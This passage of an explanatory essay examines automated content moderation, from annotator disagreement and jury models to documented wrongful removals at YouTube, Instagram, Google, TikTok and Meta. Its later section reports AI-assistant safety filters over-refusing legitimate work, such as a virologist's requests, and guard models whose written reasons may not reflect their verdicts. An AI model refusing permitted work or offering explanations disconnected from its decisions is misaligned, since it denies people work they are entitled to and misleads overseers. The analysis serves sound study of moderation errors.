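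They reply directly to He and colleagues, arguing that if models disagree in 85% of conversations about what benefits humanity, the rule leaves models to make a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. Agreement among all the models could be worse, because it would create the illusion of one correct reading.

The soup recipe example weakens this reply. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with humanity's future, so much of the 85% probably comes from models differing on whether the rule applies at all. An editor can fix that without cutting off a valuable moral debate. The reply is stronger for words such as "serious", "hateful" or "glorify", where a change of wording would decide who may speak.

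A moderator also has to either leave a post up or take it down while the debate continues. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one meaning to be useful, and that this choice is a problem only when it causes one of the harms they describe. Platforms can copy the courts' practice of recording that a case was close and letting someone reopen it.

### Juries made of predictions

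Gordon and colleagues preserved dissenting ratings by modelling every annotator separately. Their system was trained on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of about 17,000, and it predicts how any of those people would rate a new comment. An operator specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury by characteristics such as race, gender and politics. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and returns the verdict of the median jury, along with how many juries would have decided otherwise. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's membership that would reverse the verdict.

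The jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The standard classifier's error was largest for Black annotators, at 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the jury model. Moderators of online communities were also asked to design juries, and the 16 usable designs reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Annotators tended to be more divided on the reversed comments.

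Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only voting and juror selection from real juries, and left out deliberation. Their simulated jurors can't ask what the archive's case number means, or change their minds when another juror points to the caption. Each vote is an estimate based on how one person rated other comments. In a courtroom, both sides can object to the choice of jurors, but here the operator picks them and could pick racists. The researchers therefore want companies to publish the composition of their juries so that users can challenge it.

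A representative jury doesn't remove the problem either. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated pools of moderators from the decisions of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments, and measured how much of the toxicity each group perceives would be removed. As men went from 10% to 90% of the pool, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got less protection than other users until they made up about 40% of the pool, far above their share of the population. When five moderators decided each comment by majority vote, that threshold rose to about 70%. The measure counts the removal of anything a group dislikes as a gain, so it doesn't account for overblocking.

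Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, avoid the vote by giving each user a filter that learns from what that person flags. Across 100 profiles built from annotators' ratings, the personal filters reached an average F1 of 81.5%, compared with 61.8% for a single shared filter. They caught 750 of the 752 posts their users considered hateful, but also hid 311 of the 950 that their users did not. Personal filters suit offence, which differs between readers. They can't determine whether a post is illegal or should be removed for everyone, because those questions need a single public answer.

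Disagreement can also help choose which cases people should review. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) gave one model five roles, such as protecting people from harm or defending free expression, and compared the verdicts and written justifications. It focused on cases where the justifications were similar but the verdicts differed, much as judges can accept the same facts but disagree on the law. On 1,000 comments, the method scored 0.72 at ranking which ones divided human annotators, compared with 0.66 for a simple count of the split in votes and 0.5 for guessing. The gain is useful but modest, and because the five roles share one model's weaknesses, they may all agree on a case that needs review.

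### Precedents without their reasons

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built a moderation system for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) that decides by precedent. A model first summarises a post in a fixed format that keeps its most suspicious phrases. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case that is similar enough to the new post counts as a vote for its own label. If none is similar enough, the system sends the post to a person.

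When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases instead of retraining the model. The researchers tested this on posts that set men and women against each other, using a policy revision that added exceptions and changed a fifth of the labels. The system's average recall over four levels of risk fell slightly, from 83.9% to 82.8%. Recall for the best competing system, which also looks up examples in an editable library, fell from 78.6% to 66.1%.

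This is closer to legislation than to precedent. Somebody has to relabel the old cases, perhaps 8,000 of them if the changes are spread evenly through the library, and an earlier decision no longer binds later ones once its label has changed. The library stores a rationale for each case, but only for auditors, and the rationales don't count in the vote. A lawyer defending the archive's post would argue that moderators removed the supporter's post because it praised the bombing, which the archive's post does not do. *CaseLaw* can reach the same result only if the two summaries are far enough apart, or if other cases outvote the supporter's.

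A classifier can use reasons in its decisions. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) describes an image guardrail that receives the rationale for each precedent as well as its label. Removing the rationales lowered its performance slightly, by about 2%.

### Is a model's explanation a reason?

A written explanation could work as a legal reason by showing what led to the decision, or by committing the decision-maker to the same reasoning in the next case.

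The evidence that a guard model's written reasons determine its verdict is poor. *ConsisGuard* (2026) cites studies showing that models' rationales can be inconsistent, composed after the fact or only weakly connected to the decision, and notes that most evaluations of guard models score only the verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier that writes no reasoning performed about as well as a far larger guard model that does. The larger model's reasoning may therefore add little to its verdicts, or the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help.

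Some newer guards decide first and produce an explanation on request. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports that its guard's reconstructed reasoning closely resembles that of the model that trained it, with a similarity of 0.83 to 0.89. Resemblance to another model's text doesn't establish what caused the guard's decision. *RealGuard* (2026) includes a case in which a fluent explanation endorses a wrong label.

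A judge's written opinion may not show how she reached her decision either. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that scholars disagree sharply about how far considerations other than precedent influence judges, though they generally agree that these play some role. A judge might decide on instinct and find the argument afterwards. Her opinion still counts as a reason because an appeal court can reverse her if the argument fails, and because lawyers will cite it to her in later cases. If she departs from it, she will have to explain why.

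A guard's explanation normally doesn't constrain its later decisions. Suppose the explanation is that the archive's post lacked a date. The next day the guard may remove a dated post or leave up an undated one, and the system won't register a contradiction. An operator could change this by storing the explanation as a finding and checking later decisions against it. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) favours explanations built from claims and exceptions for a similar reason. A similar past case is intuitive but leaves the system's reasons unclear, while a structured argument gives the person a specific step to dispute.

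### What classifiers do better

Comparing an average classifier with an ideal court would be unfair. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If judges mostly use a few cues, a written rule with the same cues would at least let defendants see them. Courts are also slow. The man who joked about blowing up an airport waited more than two years to clear his name. Most people whose posts are removed will never hire a lawyer.

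Consistency is an advantage, although not every model has it. Lu and colleagues had several models summarise the same posts five times. With their own trained summariser, the five closest precedents never changed. With three large general models, they changed for between 8% and 23% of posts, depending on the model and the type of post. Consistent answers can also hide disagreement. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) discusses a visitor who wears brand-new shoes into an apartment where shoes are banned to keep the floor clean. People weigh both the rule's words and its purpose in such cases, and a model's answers vary less than those of a comparable group of people. If reasonable people would split nine to three, a model that always sides with the nine treats everyone alike, but its answers never reflect the view of the three.

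Consistency does not guarantee acceptance. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 1,800 participants significantly preferred judges who relied on their own expertise alone.

Classifiers have their clearest advantage over courts in testing. Nobody can retry *Jersild* with a different introduction to see whether two judges would change their votes, but an operator can run the archive's post through a classifier a thousand times, with and without the date, to learn whether the date matters. The same test can check explanations, because if the guard's stated reason is a missing date and adding one changes nothing, the explanation was false.

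Gur-Arieh and colleagues recommend a method for hard cases described by Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's early rules. The model judges a post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post goes back to the policy's writers, because their wording may need to change. Like an appeal court, they then have to decide the case, explain why, and clarify the rule for the next one.

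## What happens when classifiers are deployed?

An operator can rerun a classifier on a post with and without a date only if it already suspects that the decision was wrong. Outsiders usually learn of an error because someone lost a video or an account and complained. Four such errors, from 2017 to 2026, had different causes and needed different remedies.

### War footage from Syria

In June 2017, YouTube announced that it would rely more on technology to find extremist and terrorism-related videos. CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017) describes what happened over the following weeks to people documenting the Syrian war. Airwars, a group that monitors international airstrikes, lost at least ten videos, including one that contained nothing graphic and some that had been online for three years. YouTube also suspended the account of Eliot Higgins, who had founded an open-source investigation site.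 According to The New Arab, Hadi al-Khatib of the Syrian Archive reviewed about 900 groups and individuals and found that some 180 channels with links to Syria had closed since June.

The software had no information about the uploaders' purpose. Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Syrian Archive and the human rights group WITNESS, explain that a company would train such a classifier on material it had already defined as extremist, such as a large set of Islamic State videos. A human rights group's footage of the same explosions would look much like those videos.

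Human review did not prevent the errors. CNN reported that people still looked at almost every flagged post before YouTube removed it. A reviewer who opens a clip from a queue may have no more information about the uploader than the model had, and the flag already suggests that the clip breaks the rules.

YouTube restored the Airwars and Higgins videos after they complained, some with an age limit. Less prominent uploaders needed help. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* credits Mnemonic, the Syrian Archive's parent organisation, with getting 650,357 items reinstated across social media, though TRT World notes that this is only a fraction of what disappeared. Al Jaloud and colleagues counted at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations that had become unavailable on YouTube by May 2019, including 381 of airstrikes on hospitals and other medical facilities. Their count starts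 in 2011, so the 2017 software cannot have caused all of these losses. They add that restoring a video is nearly impossible if the person who posted it is dead, under arrest or without access to email.

### A breast-cancer poster

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image with eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. The post was part of Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. A classifier trained to identify nudity in photos removed the post with no human involved, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, even though Facebook's rules expressly allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness.

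In this case, the image contained the information needed to apply the exception to the nudity rule. The words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top, and each photograph had a description such as "ripples" or "wounds". The system did not recognise the words, so it applied the rule without the exception.

The user appealed to Facebook without success. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had chosen the case, and then argued that the Board had nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed and overturned the removal in January 2021. It called the harm irreversible because the post had been missing for the rest of the campaign month.

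Engineers could fix this kind of error. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that the company improved how Instagram identifies breast cancer context from text in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, 2,500 posts that the old system would have removed went to human reviewers instead. The figure does not show how many of those posts the reviewers left up, and the fix covers only one exception.

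### Photographs for a doctor

The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reports that a father in California, whom it calls Mark, photographed his toddler's genitals for a medical consultation. Google's systems flagged the pictures, and in February 2021 the company disabled his account for content that it said "might be illegal". Police investigated for nearly ten months and concluded that no crime had occurred. When the New York Times reported the case in 2022, Mark was still trying to recover his phone plan and more than a decade of data, including his emails and pictures of his son's first years.

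Gizmodo describes a similar case in Houston, where a paediatrician had asked for pictures to diagnose an infection. The father's phone automatically backed them up to Google Photos. The father lost his email address while he and his wife were buying a house.

No amount of training on images could have shown that a doctor had requested the photos. That fact matters even under *Ferber*, which does not cover nudity alone. Investigators could establish it by asking questions. Their finding resolved the legal question about Mark, but it didn't require Google to restore his account.

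*Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), a blog post that quotes the New York Times's later reporting, describes another case, in which a nine-year-old boy used his mother's old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. She spent weeks finding out why Google had disabled her account. The software may have described the video correctly, but the description left out who had uploaded it. Google has since changed its appeals process to review such cases up to twice, and users can add information the second time. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts under its child abuse rules in 2021, but nobody outside the company can tell how many of those cases resembled Mark's.

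### A warning about threats

On 15 September 2026, the writer Sam Illingworth posted a TikTok video about a trend in which people shared sinister images of the Cat in the Hat outside homes and schools. Some images were AI-generated and some carried threats. Police in three American states had arrested or charged teenagers. Illingworth argued that a child cannot tell such a prank from a real threat, and TikTok removed his video.

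Illingworth (2026), in *Your Own Record Will Not Save You*, accepts that the video was full of threats aimed at schools, because they were its subject. The decision did not account for his purpose in mentioning them, which was to object to the trend, and so treated mentioning threats as making them. Unlike the context of the doctor's request, his objection was in the video itself.

He appealed, and TikTok restored the video a couple of hours later. By then, he writes, it had lost its momentum, since a TikTok video gets most of its reach in the first hours. His account is the only source for the case, and he does not know whether a person watched the video at any stage. The removal was probably automated, because TikTok reports that more than 96% of its removals are.

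### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta has gone further than most companies in moving these decisions from people to software. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much prohibited adult solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. People would still decide the riskiest cases, such as appeals of disabled accounts.

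Scams are a natural place to start using classifiers, because stealing passwords has no artistic or documentary exception. But Meta also named "repetitive reviews of graphic content" as work suited to technology. Reviewing graphic content is distressing, so there is a good case for relieving people of it, but it is also the area where war reporting, medical education and gore look most alike.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only once it consistently does better than existing methods. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Appeal decisions are probably better labels than first decisions, but they cover only cases that somebody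 contested.

By June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests at Meta, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

### Errors that have nothing to do with context

On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said network security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts. Meta also blamed its systems for restrictions on a Senate candidate in Florida.

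In Brazil, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Its evidence included a translation error in which Meta's software rendered a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner as one calling him a future president. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay a daily fine. Meta denied bias and blamed technical errors, but prosecutors replied that the errors differed by candidate, which made that explanation less convincing.

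These incidents are weak evidence about whether a model can apply an exception. According to Meta, the No Kings suspension came from a security system that monitors account behavior, so it did not result from misreading a post. The translation was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes another malfunction, a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

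Engineers can repair a malfunction by finding the bug, fixing it and checking that the error count returns to normal. But the Syrian removals came from software that was working as its developers had built it, so YouTube's logs may have shown nothing abnormal. Malfunctions also tend to attract attention because they hit many accounts at once, including famous ones. In Brazil, Meta told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours, a promise that a witness with forty followers does not get.

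### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change had been "a mess". They said the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts they should leave up, according to Harrison Dupré's summary in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. One employee said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case.

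Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more actual violations. Both accounts could be true, because employees hear about the cases that go wrong, while the average also includes easy decisions that nobody complains about.

The average doesn't show how well the models handle exceptions. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes on a set of posts, 90 on ordinary posts and ten on posts that an exception protects. A model that made 67 mistakes on the ordinary posts and 20 on the protected ones would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on the protected ones. Meta has not broken its figure down this way. Without the human error rate, the 13% also doesn't show how often the models are wrong. If people were wrong in 10% of cases, the models would be wrong in 8.7%.

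A test's result also depends on who labeled its examples. If the labelers followed the internal guidance behind the Indian bus harassment error, the test would count a model's removal of the same post as correctly finding a violation.

### A million posts

As in the earlier example with 1,000 posts, most removals can be wrong when violations are rare. If 1% of a million posts violate the rules, a filter with 95% recall that wrongly flags 2% of allowed posts would flag 9,500 violating posts and 19,800 allowed ones.

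| | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 violating posts | 9,500 | 500 |
| 990,000 allowed posts | 19,800 | 970,200 |

The filter decides 98% of the posts correctly. Yet 19,800 of its 29,300 removals are mistakes, or about two in three.

Large platforms claim to do much better than this. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It also said that Meta had removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts in error, but according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta counted over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter.

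To reach 91% precision in the example, the filter could wrongly remove only about 940 posts, or 0.1% of the allowed ones. Those errors could be concentrated in one kind of post. Suppose 1,000 of the allowed posts are documentary footage of violence, and the filter removes 600 of them along with 340 of the other 989,000. It would then remove 60% of the documentary footage, even though its precision is still 91% and it wrongly removes fewer than one in 1,000 allowed posts.

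Spam makes the average even less informative. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement, so overall precision mostly reflects the largest categories. If Facebook removed 200 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 5 million posts for violence with 50% precision, the combined precision would be 91%. Meta measures precision separately for different harms, so it could publish a figure for graphic violence. Ideally, it would also publish one for posts that claim an exception.

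### Why reversals do not measure overblocking

Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of removals, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). If these reviewers see no more context than the first reviewer did, they may repeat the same mistake. But the sample at least includes removals that nobody contested.

TikTok's published precision for automated moderation does not account for mistakes that nobody successfully appealed. The company's European report for the first half of 2026 puts precision at 0.97, counting a decision as correct unless someone successfully appealed it. Users appealed about one enforcement action in twenty, and TikTok reversed 51% of those. Illingworth, who collects the company's latest figures, also reports how many removed videos it restored. In the first three months of 2026, TikTok removed 184 million videos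 worldwide and restored 8.8 million, just under 5%. In the UK, it restored 316,414 of 3,195,300, nearly 10%.

If users appeal 5% of decisions and win 51% of those appeals, TikTok reverses about 2.6% of all decisions, which leaves a precision of 97.4%. This measure counts every decision that isn't reversed as correct, so precision would be 100% if nobody appealed, and a platform could raise its score by making the appeal button harder to find.

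To estimate the real error rate, one would also need to know how many uncontested decisions were wrong. Let a be the share of decisions that users appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and u the share of uncontested decisions that are wrong. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, then:

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

TikTok publishes approximate values for a and r but nothing about u, which covers 95% of the decisions.

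| Uncontested decisions that are wrong | All decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 21.6% |
| 51% | 51.0% |

The true figure is probably well below the last row, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case. It is also unlikely to be in the first row, because some people don't know that an exception covers them and others have lost interest by the time they could object. Because not everyone with a case appeals, TikTok's higher restoration rate in the UK may mean that it makes more mistakes there, or that British users complain more.

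Older figures from Facebook show that counting only successful appeals can miss most of the mistaken removals a platform later corrects. According to Human Rights Watch, in the first three months of 2020 Facebook restored 22,900 pieces of supposed terrorist propaganda after appeals and another 199,200 without any appeal.

Appeals can also go wrong, as the French page's appeal over the teacher video showed. A reversal can reflect new information, and an appeal may fail only because the second reviewer lacked the same fact as the first. The Oversight Board has pressed Meta to let people explain their posts when they appeal, for instance that a post is satire or raises awareness. The Board's paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports that Meta has launched features for this.

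### Filters around AI assistants

AI companies publish lower false-positive figures for the classifiers around their assistants. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described filters meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters cut the success rate of synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said that false positives had fallen tenfold since it first described the system. In January 2026, its researchers reported that a redesigned version refused 0.05% of production traffic.

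At that rate, the filter would refuse 500 of every million requests. If ten of the million were truly dangerous and it caught them all, 490 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes. Most users would never notice, because few people ask about pathogens. But if 5,000 of the million requests came from people doing biology, and all the mistakes were among those 5,000, the filter would wrongly refuse almost one in ten of their requests. The refusal rate across all traffic is a fair measure of how much the filter annoys the average customer, but it gives little indication of how much the filter hinders a virologist.

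The blocked question about a worm, the warning on Boicel's Malcolm X quotation, and guard models' false alarms on role play and fiction all fit this pattern. These are anecdotes and test results, so they cannot show how common such blocks are in daily use or how often verified access prevents them.

A company that runs an image generator may use one classifier on the request and another on the finished picture, so harmless work can be blocked at either step. If each classifier wrongly blocks 2% of harmless work, and their errors are independent, together they block about 4%. For example, a textbook illustrator's request for a battlefield surgeon at work might pass the first check because it states a purpose, but the picture might fail the second because it shows the blood without the purpose.

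Having a request blocked by an assistant usually harms a user less than losing an account, because the user can rephrase the request or ask elsewhere. When Anthropic's weapons filter interrupted a conversation, Anthropic also made it easy for the user to continue with an older model that posed less risk, an option between answering and refusing. But a user whose request is blocked typically has no equivalent of the Oversight Board to appeal to, and outsiders have no public post to examine.

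### What looser thresholds let through

Every platform could reduce overblocking by raising its thresholds. Suppose the filter in the million-post example then wrongly flagged only 0.5% of allowed posts, but its recall fell from 95% to 80%. Wrongful removals would fall from 19,800 to 4,950, and missed violations would rise from 500 to 2,000. The platform would spare about ten legitimate posts for every extra violation it missed. Most people would accept that for swearing or mild nudity, but not for threats or images of child abuse.

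Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company halved enforcement mistakes in the United States after loosening its approach in January 2025, while the share of views going to violating posts stayed largely unchanged for most problems. TechRound notes small increases in the same report. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and graphic violence rose to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the change to tuning its filters to make fewer wrongful removals.

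The extra 0.01% is only one view in 10,000, and mistakes fell by half, but prevalence is a poor measure of bullying. A cruel post seen by thirty classmates barely affects prevalence on Facebook, yet it may do more harm than a tasteless joke with a million views. Social Media Today also points out that a company that removes much less will naturally make fewer mistakes, and that Meta's proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20%. That leaves more of the abuse to be reported by the people who see it first, often its targets.

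Later prevalence figures are hard to compare with these because Meta has changed how it trains the reviewers who label its samples, which it says pushed some earlier figures up. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, graphic violence rose from about 0.15% to 0.20% of views on Facebook, while nudity and sexual activity fell from about 0.10% to 0.07%. Meta attributes the rise to world events and credits language models with closing gaps in the enforcement of its nudity and sexual activity rules.

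Bluesky's missed posts on ModerationBench suggest that a platform can be too cautious about false positives. Harrison Dupré writes that Meta has left up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users reported them.

Better use of context could reduce both kinds of error, which changing the threshold cannot do. The Oversight Board describes a Polish Facebook post showing a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. The text spoke of "curtains that hang themselves" and of spring cleaning, and the user identified as transphobic in their profile. Meta's automated systems missed all of this and left the post up. Without its context the picture looked harmless, just as the Syrian footage looked alarming without its own. A lower threshold might have caught the post, but it would also have flagged many harmless pictures of curtains.

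A platform can also keep a strict threshold and make its mistakes less harmful. Google could report a suspicious photograph and block anyone from sharing it without deleting ten years of a family's email. Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 posts and videos that its own reports cited as evidence and found that 619 were gone. For war footage, it proposes an independent archive, modelled partly on the American system for preserving evidence of child abuse, that would hold removed material for investigators. YouTube could still take a bombing video off the public site within minutes, and a prosecutor could find it in the archive years later.
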